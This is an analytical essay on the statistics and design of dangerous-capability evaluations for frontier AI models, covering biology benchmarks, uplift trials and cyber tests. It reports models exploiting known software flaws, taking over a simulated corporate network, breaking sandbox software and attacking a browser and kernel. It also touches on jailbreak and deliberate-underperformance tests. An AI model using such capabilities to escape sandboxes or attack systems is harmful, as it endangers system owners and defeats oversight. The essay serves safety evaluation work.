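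So a reader can't use the formula to compare a single-attempt score in one system card with a four-attempt score in another. Working backwards from Sol's 68.7% would give a single-attempt rate of 25%, less than half the true figure. The number of attempts can also be hard to spot. ExploitBench combines five attempts at each flaw and credits every step the model reached in any of them. On Irregular's long attack scenarios, Sol solved six of ten at least once, with an average success rate of 27%. OpenAI's summary doesn't give the number of attempts.

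Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is a suitable measure for an attacker who can retry easily and see when an attempt has worked. The single-attempt success rate is more relevant for someone following a model's laboratory advice, who might lose weeks on a wrong answer and never find out which step was at fault.

Evaluators also have to decide how to count runs that break off. Engadget reports that GPT-6 Astra solved every run it finished on the UK range. Counting only finished runs has the same weakness as leaving out refusals. The success rate would be too high if runs tended to break off when the model was stuck.

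### Who or what grades

A flag proves that a model broke into a test system, but not that it used the intended route. ExploitGym therefore adds a second check, in which an AI agent confirms that the model used the flaw it was given. ExploitBench gives full credit whenever the model gains complete control. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but gained control through a different one it recalled from its training. It would have received no credit under ExploitGym's rule. Both rules are defensible, because an attacker doesn't care which flaw works, but a test of whether the model can develop a new attack should not credit it for recalling an old one.

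Graders make mistakes too. SEC-Bench Pro, a public test of finding flaws in the engines that run web pages' code, includes a program that checks whether a model's demonstration depends on the intended flaw. OpenAI found that the program often couldn't trace the cause accurately enough, which limited how high models could score. OpenAI had another AI agent audit each solution instead, and told the test's maintainer about the improvement. The change probably made the grading more accurate, but scores from before and after it aren't comparable. An AI grader can also make errors, so people need to check a sample of its decisions.

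### How precise a score is

A test contains only some of the questions that its authors could have asked. With a pass rate of p on n questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of the resulting chance error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

A model's true rate is what it would score on an endless supply of similar questions. If the questions are independent and there are enough of them, the measured score falls within about two standard errors of the true rate 95% of the time. The standard error doesn't measure whether the questions fairly represent a larger test suite.

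Astra scored 55.78% on 322 virology questions, with a standard error of 2.8 points. The threshold is 31%, so chance can't explain why Astra scored above it. The tacit-knowledge test is much less precise because it has few questions. With refusals excluded, Astra scored 86.4% on 44 questions, with a standard error of 5.2 points. Two standard errors either side of that score gives a range of about 76% to 97%, which includes the 80% threshold, so Astra's pass is only probable even under SecureBio's rule. Small differences between models are even weaker evidence. On TroubleshootingBench, for example, Sol's and Astra's scores differ by less than one question out of 156.

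Questions are often not independent, and the formula then gives too small a standard error. SRE-Bench's 262 tasks are variants of only 19 original programs. The formula gives a standard error of 3.1 points for Sol's single-attempt score. If Sol always did equally well on every variant of a program, there would effectively be only 19 tasks, and the standard error would be 11.4 points. The true standard error is probably between these two figures.

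The formula is also unreliable when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. For 12 successes in 12 attempts it gives an error of zero, yet a model with a true success rate of 78% would get the same result about one time in 20. For the same reason, repeated failure on a few tasks offers little reassurance. Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges, but a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each would also fail all seven about 6% of the time.

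Reporting the best of several results also tends to inflate the score. OpenAI says the scores on its launch page are the highest achieved at any effort level. If a model performed equally well at five effort levels and each score had an independent standard error of 3 points, the highest score would on average be about 3.5 points too high. In a safety test, this errs on the side of caution because it overstates the model's dangerous capabilities.

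The Astra card gives 95% intervals for OpenAI's tests of fixed jailbreak prompts and deliberate underperformance, and for the UK institute's estimate of how hard a maths problem Astra can solve without written reasoning. The card's text on biology and cyber capabilities, which supports two of the verdicts, gives single figures without intervals. Readers can work out a rough interval wherever the card states the number of questions.

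### Comparing with people

To collect a human baseline, an evaluator recruits people with specified qualifications, has them take the test under set conditions, scores their answers by the same rule as the model's, and summarizes their scores as one number. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI used 19 scientists with a PhD and more than a year of laboratory experience. Those criteria admit both recent PhD graduates and people with decades of practice, and a different mix would have produced a different baseline.

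How the experts' answers are combined into a baseline matters as much as how the experts are recruited. On the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI scores the experts' most common answer to each question instead of taking the 80th percentile of their scores, which usually gives a higher score than a typical expert would get. If five experts were each right 70% of the time, independently, the majority would be right 84% of the time on a question with two options. Most of the individual experts may therefore score below the test's 80% threshold, which would make it a stricter comparison than it appears.

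A small group of experts could give a misleading 80th percentile even if an evaluator could draw them at random from the whole profession. A group of 12 would have a 7% chance (0.8^12) of including nobody from the top fifth, which would make the estimate too low. It would also have about a 7% chance of including five or more people from the top fifth, which would tend to make the estimate too high. The chance of missing the top fifth entirely falls to 1.4% with 19 experts and to about 0.03% with the 36 in SecureBio's virology baseline. In practice, evaluators get the people who are available and willing, which can bias the estimate in ways that a larger group wouldn't fix.

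Astra scored 12 points above the TroubleshootingBench mark, which is based on the scores of 12 experts. Replacing one expert would hardly change the mark if the experts just above and below it scored close to it. But if the next expert above it scored 50%, a slightly different group could have put the mark above Astra's score. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the 12 scores.

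## Biological and chemical tests

Tests of biological ability vary in realism, from multiple-choice questions to trials in which beginners do laboratory experiments with a model's advice. The published scores for GPT-6 Astra come mostly from question sets and prediction tasks, and the main laboratory trial used models about a year older.

### Questions about failed experiments

The tacit-knowledge set is the most artificial, because the model only has to choose among four options. OpenAI built the 60 questions with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and has not published them. They cover five stages of making a biological threat. An outsider could answer some of them only by knowing people in the field or tracking down a paper's authors. Others concern problems that only somebody who has tried the procedure should recognise. Astra scored 63.33%, or 90% with refusals counted as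 correct. The experts' most common answers scored 80%.

Astra has never tried a procedure, so its high score on these questions needs an explanation. Somebody may have written the answers down after all, or a model may be able to work them out from general principles. The wrong options may also be easy to rule out, a common weakness of multiple-choice tests. If so, the score overstates what Astra could tell a beginner who asked the same questions without supplying options.

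The virology set makes guessing much harder. A random answer to a question with six statements has a 1 in 64 chance of being completely right. Virologists with a PhD, or working towards one, wrote and reviewed the set's 322 questions for SecureBio. Astra scored 55.78%, well above the experts' 31%. But the model only has to judge statements that someone else thought of, whereas a scientist with a failed experiment has to come up with the possible causes.

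ProtocolQA Open-Ended doesn't provide a list of answers to choose from. Each of its 108 questions describes a commonly published procedure with a glaring error in it, reports what happened in the laboratory, and asks how to fix the procedure. The expert baseline is 54%, and Astra scored 41.36%. Even with refusals counted as correct, Astra was about nine questions short of the baseline.

Of the four sets, TroubleshootingBench is closest to the problems a working scientist faces, because its procedures come from its authors' own laboratory practice. OpenAI required authors who adapted a published procedure to change at least several steps significantly, so that a model couldn't simply look it up. The 156 questions describe subtle or realistic mistakes and the failures that followed. Astra scored 48.44%, compared with a mark of 36.4%.

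The experts did better on glaring errors in well-known procedures than on subtle errors in unpublished ones, as one would expect. Astra did slightly better on the subtle errors, although its training data probably included many of the well-known procedures. This is some evidence that Astra reasons about laboratory problems and doesn't only recall published text, but it isn't strong evidence, because the two scores are 7 points apart and chance could easily produce that gap with so few questions.

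### Predicting the results of experiments

In OpenAI's four tests for the Critical threshold, the model receives real experimental data and must predict results it hasn't seen. All four use biology that poses little danger in itself.

The AAV test concerns the protein shell of a virus that gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, developed the test. The model gets 5,000 variants of the shell with a measurement of how well each one assembles, and it can search the web and write and run programs. It then predicts the measurements for 1,100 more variants. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts all the variants in the right order and about 0 if it guesses at random. A simple method based on a freely available protein model scores 0.288. Astra scores 0.528, about three-quarters of the way from the simple method's score to the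 threshold of 0.60.

For the SHP2 test, Velocity Bio, which produces measurements for drug discovery, changed one building block of the protein at a time and measured each change's effect under three sets of conditions. Several of the altered proteins were surprisingly active, so a model can't do well just by assuming that changes are harmful. The score, R², is the share of the variation in the results that the predictions explain. Astra scored 0.40, which means its typical error was 77% as large as it would have been if Astra had predicted the average result every time. At the threshold of 0.60, it would be 63% as large.

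The coronavirus test covers three newly studied bat viruses and 35 mammals' versions of the cell-surface protein that these viruses use to enter cells. The model predicts and ranks how well each virus enters cells with each version. There are at most 105 combinations, so a small difference between two models' scores means little.

In the fourth test, researchers let a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) evolve for 30 days alongside a plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA) and read the genetic sequences every day. At each daily checkpoint, the model receives the results so far and estimates how likely each possible mutation is to appear next. It can use specialised biological models as tools. Its error score is lower when it gave higher probabilities to the mutations that did appear.

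If the error score is an average in natural logarithms, as is usual, Astra's best score of 12.58 is what someone would get by choosing blindly among about 290,000 equally likely mutations. The threshold of 9.40 corresponds to choosing among about 12,000. To reach the threshold, Astra would have to assign the real mutations probabilities about 24 times as high.

| Test | Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, best version | Threshold |
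|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV packaging | Rank correlation | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.60 |
| SHP2 | R² | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | Composite score | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Phage–plasmid evolution | Error (lower is better) | – | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Progress is clearest on SHP2. Astra closed a third of the gap between Sol and the threshold, and two more gains of the same size would reach it. That could happen soon, since new flagship models arrive every few months, but a single gain isn't enough to establish a trend.

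Sol and Astra scored almost the same on the AAV test. A model given 5,000 measured examples and a computer can train an ordinary statistical predictor, and both models may have done about as well as that approach allows. If so, the test mainly measures skill at data analysis, and a later model might pass it by finding a better statistical method without understanding more about viruses.

The phage threshold may be too hard to reach. OpenAI based it partly on a statistical method that uses mutations seen repeatedly in other runs of the experiment, while Astra seems to get data only from the run it is predicting. Astra might have come closer to the threshold with the same information, so its large shortfall is weaker evidence of limited understanding than it appears.

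Astra also scored low on the two design tests that OpenAI is retiring. In one, the model gets five proteins designed to attach to the same spot on a target and has to identify which ones do. Only one does, but OpenAI doesn't tell the model that. Astra scored 0.0%, compared with 7.6% for Sol and a threshold of 30%. Picking one protein at random each time would score about 20%, so Astra was probably naming several proteins or none. Its score is therefore weak evidence of what it knows about proteins. In the other test, the model designs DNA sequences and competes with Ledidi, a free design program. Astra won 11.27% of the contests and Sol won 13.7%, both far below the threshold of 90%.

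### SecureBio's tests of Astra

Astra's results in SecureBio's tests were mixed on knowledge and better on longer tasks. It set records on the Virology Capabilities Test (57.8%) and its second version (57.7%). It scored 65.9% on a test about human pathogens, about the same as Sol's 66.5%, and 61.6% on WCB, below Sol's 67.6%. These scores exclude refused questions. In OpenAI's own run of the virology questions, Astra scored 60.2% when calculated the same way. The difference from SecureBio's result is within chance error.

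Knowledge tests like these are no longer very useful for comparing models with experts. In April 2026, SecureBio had a week to test two versions of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. The model exceeded all the expert scores on these tests. It also did well on tasks for agents, but SecureBio called those results less conclusive. The tasks for agents have since become the more useful part of SecureBio's work, because scores on them can still rise.

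One test asks a model to rebuild specialised biological AI models from the papers that describe them. OpenAI reports that across six such tasks, the helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance and Sol reached 69%. If this ability keeps improving, withholding a risky biological model will offer less protection, because a description of it might be enough to recreate it. The two Astra versions were also the first models to complete SecureBio's protein design task within its limits on time and computing power.

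Companies that make DNA to order screen what customers ask for, and SecureBio has a benchmark for whether a model could help somebody get past that screening. The helpful-only versions of Astra and Sol averaged 0.728 and 0.726. One of Astra's answers was the first SecureBio had seen get full marks on both grading criteria, but SecureBio's experts had doubts about its efficiency and reliability and were uncertain whether the plan would work in practice. A single good answer matters more here than on a question set because an attacker would need only one. However, the attacker would also have to recognise it, which SecureBio's experts could not do with confidence in this case.

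### The November tests

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI published the card for GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, and again rated both models High in biology and chemistry. thezvi writes that scores fell slightly on the High tests and rose slightly overall on the Critical tests. He doubts that the models have reached Critical in biology but isn't confident that they haven't.

The card also adds exploratory tests (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. Someone who can predict results well would waste less time on ideas that don't work. Unlike the SHP2 and AAV tests, Bio-Probe isn't tied to one kind of molecule. But with only 21 results, if a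 model predicted 70% of them correctly, the standard error would be 10 percentage points.

EUREKA-Bench asks the model to invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI measures the accuracy of each method and grades its novelty separately. The benchmark comes closer than any of the September tests to testing for the creative ideas that OpenAI considers a bottleneck for experts. Novelty is a matter of opinion, unlike accuracy, which is easy to check against held-out results. A grader who doesn't know the literature well could mistake an old idea for a new one.

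Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, tested how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself in simulation. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its initial findings. This test is relevant to the route to Critical in which a model completes the whole engineering process without a human, a route the four prediction tests don't cover. However, a simulation includes only the failures its designers anticipated. Real experiments often fail for reasons that nobody wrote down, and OpenAI's troubleshooting questions are meant to cover those failures.

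SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. SecureBio first got access to the model on 26 October and received near-final versions on 6 November. It delivered its report a week later, four days before the release.

SecureBio's most important finding was that, with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused questions about getting past DNA screening, which GPT-6 Astra had often refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. A change in raw scores on this benchmark could therefore reflect a change in refusals rather than ability. SecureBio avoided this problem by also testing a version without biological safeguards.

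### Experts working with a model

Anthropic puts more weight on what people produce with its models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the company was the only one of seven developers to have run an uplift trial by July 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

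A test with groups this small can detect only large effects. If the plans' scores within each group had a standard deviation of 15 points out of 100, the standard error of the difference between two groups of nine would be about 7 points. The model would then have to raise the average score by about 14 points for the result to be distinguishable from chance.

Later trials involved experts. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that experts using Claude Opus 4.5 scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than experts using earlier models. The protocols they produced with Opus 4.5 still contained errors that would have made them fail. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't reached the next threshold, which at the time was the ability to raise a state's second-tier weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. But it said the case was less clear than it would like, partly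 because it knew little about such programmes. Governments keep that information secret, so a better test of the model wouldn't have removed the uncertainty.

In September 2026, Anthropic used similar reasoning for Claude Opus 5.5, which it treats as having CB-1 capabilities (known weapons) but not CB-2 capabilities (novel weapons). Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that model. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit how well Opus 5.5 can replace scarce experts.

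The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which thezvi quotes at length, describes a test in which 16 experts worked on a phage scenario and another 16 on a rare-earth scenario, all with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing their reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen participants in the phage scenario and 14 in the rare-earth scenario said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. If participants used all 16 hours, or two working days, the graders' estimate implies that the model saved them about 13 working days.

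However, no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 nearly doubled the estimated time to reproduce a report, but even the best reports were far from a plan that would work. This may be because the model mostly adds work that takes people a long time, such as searching the literature and running computations, and adds little of the judgment that makes a plan feasible. The failures Anthropic described support this explanation. The model cited papers with only superficial relevance, overestimated how new its ideas were, and misjudged which technical details mattered.

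The figure of 15 days is also an estimate. No group of experts did the task without the model, so the graders had to imagine how long such a group would have needed. People often misjudge how long a task would take them, and the participants had just spent two days relying on the model. A longer report would also take longer to reproduce, even if the extra pages were useless. On the other hand, the teams reported significant problems with the product and its tools, and the same model might have helped them more with better software.

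A small control group would make the estimate much more convincing. If four expert teams worked for 15 days without a model, and graders scored their reports without knowing which teams had used one, Anthropic could check whether 15 days was roughly right. That would be expensive, but the estimate supports a decision about one of the most dangerous capabilities Anthropic tests for. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but he asks what result would have put it above and doubts that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability.

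### Beginners in a laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, is the most realistic test because novices had to do the laboratory work themselves. Of the novices who could use models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. Yet the same generation of models outscored most expert virologists on troubleshooting questions.

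The small number of successes is part of the answer. A rough 95% interval for the effect runs from 9 percentage points worse with models to 6 points better, and the upper end would mean that models nearly doubled the success rate. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to detect a doubling reliably, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

A long task also dilutes help with any one step. Suppose a project has five steps and a novice succeeds at each one 57% of the time. The novice then completes the whole project 6% of the time. If a model's advice raises the success rate to 75% on two steps but doesn't help with the other three, which might depend on steady hands or good timing, the novice completes the project about 10% of the time. This would be a real increase in risk, but a trial of this size would detect it only about one time in six.

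The question sets compare a model with specialists who answer without help from colleagues, whereas the trial compares people who have a model with people who have the rest of the internet, including videos of scientists doing the work. A model can therefore beat a virologist at diagnosing a written problem and still add little for a beginner who can watch videos of the procedure.

The other uplift trials suggest that models from 2025 helped novices a lot with planning and much less with practical work. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, novices with models did far better at writing feasible protocols than novices without them. Zhang and colleagues also found a large advantage on difficult computer tasks, but Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit when people had to carry out the work. Newer models could change this if they got better at, for example, diagnosing failed experiments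 from photographs and follow-up questions. Laboratory robots could also change it by taking over some of the work that novices find hardest.

The trial is therefore good evidence that models from mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is weak evidence about Astra and about unusually talented or persistent people. A few people in both groups completed the core tasks. Someone planning an attack might be more like those few than like the average participant, and might have much more time than the trial allowed.

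### Chemical weapons

Published tests of chemical ability are scarce. All ten tests that OpenAI describes in Astra's section on biological and chemical capabilities, including two it is retiring, are about biology. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 has one section on chemical risks, which takes up less than a page, while the biology section runs for about twelve pages.

OpenAI puts biology first because a biological attack could do more harm. Anthropic also puts it first, citing the "high consequences and increasing plausibility" of biological risk. A disease can spread from person to person long after an attack, whereas a chemical harms only the people it reaches. Because time is limited and there are few qualified experts, it makes sense to test for the worse outcome first.

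But while this is a reason to care more about biology, it doesn't show that biology tests can replace chemistry tests. They may work reasonably well as a replacement for the High threshold. Someone who can diagnose a failed biology experiment probably has some general laboratory sense, and models that improve at biology have usually improved at chemistry too. OpenAI also assesses the two areas as one category, so if a model's biology scores justify treating it as High, the rating covers chemical weapons too, whether or not anybody has tested it on them.

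The substitution is much harder to defend for the Critical threshold, because the four prediction tests cover proteins, viruses and evolution, none of which has an obvious counterpart in designing a new chemical weapon. The companies may have run chemistry tests that they prefer not to describe, since even the choice of questions could give an attacker ideas.

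## Cyber tests

Cyber tests can get much closer to the real danger than biology tests can, because a model can attack a copy of real software without endangering anyone. Evaluators still began with artificial capture-the-flag puzzles. As models mastered the easy ones, evaluators moved to more realistic targets: first known flaws in real software, then cyber ranges, and finally current products with no planted flaws.

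GPT-5.6 Sol's results show why evaluators needed the later tests, because its capture-the-flag score alone would have badly overstated its abilities. Sol solved 96.7% of OpenAI's internal capture-the-flag set, but only 34 of 226 challenges involving current off-the-shelf software and hardware. It also failed every attempt at the hardest cyber range of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

### Capture-the-flag puzzles

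A capture-the-flag puzzle is a small program or website with a deliberate weakness and a hidden string of text, the flag, that the player can reach by exploiting it. Security specialists use these puzzles for training and competitions, so evaluators already had a large supply. A program can also mark the answers. But the player knows a weakness exists, has little irrelevant material to search, and faces nobody watching for intruders.

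AISI adapted public puzzles before it began building its own cyber ranges. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the puzzles were unrealistic and too simple, and that they represented defensive monitoring poorly. Some would also soon be too easy. According to harshitrathod (2026), a blogger who summarised Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model solved every puzzle in the public set Cybench, with an average success rate of 100% on single attempts.

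AISI's own hardest puzzles stayed difficult for a little longer. Digital Today reports that in April 2026 GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4% on them, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. This doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was better, because chance could plausibly explain a 2.8-point gap with fewer than about 2,000 independent attempts per model. GPT-5.5 also took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a puzzle that AISI thought could take a human expert about 12 hours. That speed would help an attacker with many small targets, but it's weak evidence of how the model would perform against a large target where most of the work is deciding where to look.

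### Known flaws in real software

Evaluators then began testing models on flaws in real software that its makers had already repaired. They know each flaw exists and can check whether an attack uses it. Criminals use repaired flaws too, because many organisations install updates late. The main drawback is contamination, since a model's training data may include descriptions of the flaw.

ExploitBench contains 41 such flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets the source code and its history, a short description of the flaw, the fix, working copies of the engine from before and after the fix, and the usual debugging tools. It doesn't get an example that triggers the flaw. A program then checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the flawed code to making the engine run whatever code the attacker wants. The engine keeps its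 ordinary protections, but a complete browser adds further layers of protection. OpenAI reports that Astra got the full score even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

ExploitGym is broader than ExploitBench. Of its 869 challenges, 502 concern ordinary programs written in C or C++, 181 concern V8, and 186 concern the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model gets the source code, a compiled copy of the program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so it starts further along than it does in ExploitBench. It must then turn this into a complete attack on a remote copy, without internet access and within a token limit.

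According to OpenAI, Astra succeeded on 42.4% of the challenges, Sol on 30.3%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 30.4% and Claude Opus 5 on 22.0%. Specialised training can matter as much as a new generation of model. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives 25.95% for GPT-5.5 in June and 39.5% for a version OpenAI built for security work. The specialised version outscored Sol, which came out later, although OpenAI may have changed the test between the two measurements. A general model's score therefore doesn't show the most someone could get out of it.

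SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws, using 183 known ones in V8 and in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's equivalent engine. The model succeeds if it produces a demonstration that triggers the intended flaw, and it doesn't have to gain control of anything. Astra scored 85.4% and Sol 79.1%, a difference of about 12 flaws that could plausibly be due to chance. GPT-5.5 scored 63.1% in June, but OpenAI has since improved the grading, so some of Astra's apparent gain over GPT-5.5 may come from the grading change.

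SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what compiled programs do. The programs handle things like network protocols, file formats, malware repair and the software inside devices. The model can inspect and run each program, and must meet all six objectives to get credit. Astra solved 88.0% of the 262 tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, leaving about two unsolved. The underlying programs were written privately, so Astra is unlikely to have solved the tasks from memory. OpenAI first used SRE-Bench in the Astra card, and the test already has almost no room left to measure a better model.

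| Test | Task | What counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Attack a browser engine through 41 known flaws | Share of 16 steps reached, over five attempts | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws into attacks | Full control through the intended flaw | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find 183 known flaws in two browser engines | A demonstration that triggers the intended flaw | 79.1% | 85.4% |
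| SRE-Bench | Work out what 262 compiled programs do | All six objectives, on the first attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |

### Partial credit and complete attacks

Astra looks like a perfect attacker on ExploitBench but fails more than half the time on ExploitGym. Scoring rules might seem to explain the gap, since ExploitBench gives partial credit and ExploitGym does not. A model that reached 15 of the 16 steps on every ExploitBench flaw would score 94% without producing one complete attack, but it would score zero under ExploitGym's rule.

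Sol's 78.5% on ExploitBench is therefore hard to interpret. Sol might have completed attacks on about three-quarters of the flaws and made no progress on the rest, or it might have got most of the way on all of them and finished none. These outcomes imply very different levels of danger. The number of complete attacks would show which one happened, but the average doesn't.

Partial credit can't explain why Astra scored higher on ExploitBench than on ExploitGym, though. A model can only score 100% on ExploitBench by gaining full control at least once on each of the 41 flaws, so Astra would have scored 100% even without credit for intermediate steps. The gap may instead arise because ExploitBench combines five attempts, accepts an attack through a different flaw from the one it supplied, and covers different software. Contamination may also have helped, since Astra scored only 39.0% on OpenAI's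 newer version with recent flaws.

ExploitGym's total also doesn't show which kinds of software Astra can exploit, which matters to a defender who runs Linux servers, for example. Astra's 42.4% is about 368 successes. They could be spread evenly over all three kinds of software, or Astra could have solved 73% of the challenges on ordinary programs and none on V8 or the Linux kernel, which are probably harder.

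I think system cards should report both the share of complete attacks and the partial-credit score. The first is the better measure of what a model can do alone today. Partial credit gives earlier warning, since a model that keeps stopping one step short may need only a small improvement, or a few minutes of help from a skilled person, to finish. ExploitBench's grader already records both, so publishing them together would take almost no extra work.

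### Cyber ranges

An attacker who has taken over one program still has to find a route to other machines, get access to them and recover from mistakes. Cyber ranges test these skills together. AISI says that the weaknesses in its ranges form a chain and that the model starts with access to the network.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that Mythos Preview solved it in April 2026 and describes the route through it as complex but already known to be vulnerable. By the end of that month, GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI drew the limited conclusion from the Mythos tests that the model "can exploit systems with weak security posture", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI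 Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

Success on a long chain of steps can rise suddenly. If a model passes each of 32 steps 95% of the time and a failed step ends the run, it will complete about 15 steps on average and finish 19% of its runs. At 98% per step, it will complete about 23 steps on average and finish 52% of its runs. An evaluator who reports only whether a model has ever finished the range would miss most of this improvement, because a model that finishes one run in ten would be reported the same way as one that finishes nine in ten.

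AISI designed its next range, Zero Energy, without a planted route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research, split into separately managed parts for corporate work, administration, and research and development. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The protections included a dedicated machine for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that looks for malicious activity on each computer. The model started without login details, and its only instruction was to take administrative control of the research systems.

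Both Astra models succeeded in every run they finished, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, as Engadget reports. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Its success rate is 92% if that run counts as a failure. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

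| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs on Zero Energy | None | 11 of 11 finished | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost in tokens | – | $429 | $168 |

Results on a task this long depend heavily on the token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million, at least half of the successes would have become failures. Sol's failures are also specific to the budget and software that AISI gave it.

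Some features of Zero Energy made it easier to attack than a well-run company network. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, so the test provides little evidence of whether they could have broken in from outside. AISI had to turn off some Windows protections, including one for stored passwords, because they didn't work well on the simulated machines. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Other differences may have made it harder. For example, the network had no old, forgotten systems, which are often the easiest way into a real company's network.

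### What a range without defenders leaves out

The most important thing Zero Energy lacked was a security team. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no human or AI investigated alerts or responded to them. Mathur calls the network "weakly defended", while Help Net Security calls it "hardened". Both descriptions are fair, because AISI configured the machines carefully but included no active defenders.

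A real intruder has to avoid detection, because a failed attempt might set off an alarm, and defenders can then disconnect machines, change passwords and study what the intruder did. In a range without penalties for alerts, a model can make many attempts that set off alarms and lose only time. Success there shows that the model can find a route, but not that it can do so undetected.

Speed also matters more when defenders are watching. If they had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder in each hour, GPT-6.2 Astra would complete a run of median length about 45% of the time and GPT-6 Astra only about 11% of the time, although both succeed in every finished run when nobody interferes. Real defenders don't have a constant chance of success, but this is a reason to take the fall in median run length from 42.6 hours to 15.4 seriously, even though the success rate had no room to rise.

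AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. I think that's right for the task AISI set, but not for attacks on defended companies, because defenders could push the success rate well below what AISI measured. All 12 runs were also on the same network, Zero Energy, so they show that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on that network but not how many others it could take over.

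Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks without human help, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. The second claim depends much more on many companies' poor security than on how the models would perform against the best-protected companies.

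AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test models from two starting positions, one outside and one inside. That would fix the problem with the starting position. Adding a team of defenders would probably make the tests more informative, but runs would be expensive, and they would be hard to repeat because the defenders would learn from one run to the next.

### Real products

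The most realistic tests use software and devices that people rely on today. Evaluators don't have to invent weaknesses, and a model's training data can't describe undiscovered flaws. But evaluators have to keep successful attacks secret until the maker has fixed the product, so outsiders can rarely check the results.

OpenAI's Sandbox Bench is a small step in this direction. Its 22 challenges use software modelled on what OpenAI uses internally. Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets (45.5%): 4 of the 5 programs that run code, 5 of the 14 that read files, and 1 of the 3 that control outgoing network traffic. Sol broke one. With so few challenges, the rough 95% range for Astra runs from about 24% to 67%, so the test shows a large improvement over Sol but doesn't measure Astra's ability precisely. OpenAI notes that it doesn't rely on any of this software alone for security, since further barriers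 surround it.

For the supervised attacks on a browser and an operating system, OpenAI gave Astra the source code, working copies and standard tools, and asked it to find unknown flaws. The browser attack took 29 hours on the build that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours on the official release.

The first success would have been misleading if nobody had checked the build. The second suggests that the missing protections weren't the main obstacle, since Astra got past them in less than half the time it had already spent. It doesn't show how long Astra would have needed had it started with the official release.

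Astra also successfully attacked a hardened version of an operating-system kernel within 12 hours. The attack gives full control of the machine to someone who can already run programs on it with limited rights. An outsider would first need another way to get onto the machine.

Astra did more work than the hours suggest, because it could run up to 64 subagents at once. Its 41 hours on the browser could include as many as 2,600 hours of work by individual agents. That matters less to a well-funded attacker, who can buy the same computing power, than to an amateur.

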